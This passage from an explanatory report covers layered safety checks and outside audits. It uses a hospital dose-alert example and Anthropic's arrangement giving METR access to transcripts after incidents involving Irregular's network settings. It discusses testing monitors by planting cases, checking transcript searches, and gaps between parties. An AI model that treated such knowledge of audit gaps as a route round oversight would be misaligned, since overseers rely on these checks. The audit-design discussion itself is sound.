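The hospital can add the results to its coverage table as a new column, with the date and the number of errors behind each figure. "Catches 90 percent" means little without the note "18 of 20, planted in May". These invented results show how the table might change:

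| Row | Result | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Limits for high-risk drugs | Two pharmacists found 12 and 10 errors, with six in common | Software compares every limit with an electronic copy of the handbook |
| Calculator and limits use the same unit | The engineer who reads the files missed all five planted unit errors | Software rejects mismatched units |
| Threshold fits the score scale | The check caught 10 of 10 planted errors | Keep the check |
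| Someone on duty reads the alerts | The night pharmacist answered six of 10 test alerts in time | A second person gets the alert after five minutes |
| Patient's weight is right | A past incident that no existing check could have caught | Add the row, a check and an owner |

Even catching 10 out of 10 errors is limited evidence, because a check that catches 74 percent of errors on average would catch all 10 about 5 percent of the time.

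Before removing a check that never finds anything, the hospital should plant some errors to see whether the check works. If it catches them and other checks catch the same ones, the hospital loses little by dropping it and can spend the time on a weaker row. If no other check catches them, the hospital should keep it, even if years pass between real errors.

Every error found in use should also lead to a change in the table, because otherwise the same kind of error can get through again. The accountable owner changes the row that should have caught the error, or adds one, and searches past orders for the same fault.

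### What outside auditors need to see

An auditor who examines only the integrator's files is doing another partial check. To judge the whole configuration, auditors need evidence from every party:

| What auditors need | What it lets them judge |
|---|---|
| The complete coverage table, including empty cells and assumptions | Whether every important condition has a check and an owner |
| Every party's configuration records | Whether settings that had to agree did agree |
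| A full list of runs, and a second list from billing or server logs | Whether anyone has left runs out |
| Transcripts and network logs that the auditors choose themselves | Whether the parties' own selection was typical |
| The criteria of past searches, and how the searches did on planted cases | How much "we found nothing" is worth |
| Interviews with staff at every party | Who believed that somebody else was checking |

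Anthropic's agreement with METR includes some of this. METR can read transcripts from outside the period in which the incidents occurred, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The wider period matters because the January incident predates everything Anthropic found in July. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic went further in October and gave METR researchers the same access to its internal systems as employees.

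Security specialists in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* disagreed about how much this would achieve. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed it as the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs called it a real step but argued that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents and leave some areas unreviewed.

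Krell is right about the volume. Six people each reading one transcript an hour for 40 hours a week would need more than two years to read 30,000. They could accomplish much more by testing Anthropic's own searches, for example by planting cases and comparing the lists of runs.

Krell also raises the problem that the researchers see only part of one company's work, which more staff wouldn't solve. The terms Anthropic published in September cover its own transcripts and employees, and don't mention Irregular's network settings or records. An auditor with full access to Anthropic could confirm what the prompt said about the internet, but might still not be able to find out who at Irregular was supposed to close the connection.

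Access to several companies is hard to arrange after an incident, when each has lawyers and customers to consider. Irregular recommends that companies agree in advance on how to share transcripts. The contract between the parties can give one auditor access to all of them, with rules for protecting trade secrets and patients' data. CAISI suggests that companies that can't share transcripts at least publish the configurations they used and how they reviewed the results. Outsiders can then spot inconsistent settings, but they still have to trust the company's account of what happened in the runs.

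At the hospital, auditors could pick one night-time order with a high danger score and ask each party for its records. The hospital supplies the order and the rota; the integrator supplies the calculated dose, the threshold and the alert address; and the host supplies the classifier's score and the message log. If the score was 0.97, the threshold was 0.85 and the host has no record of a message, the auditors know that an alert went missing and where to start looking.
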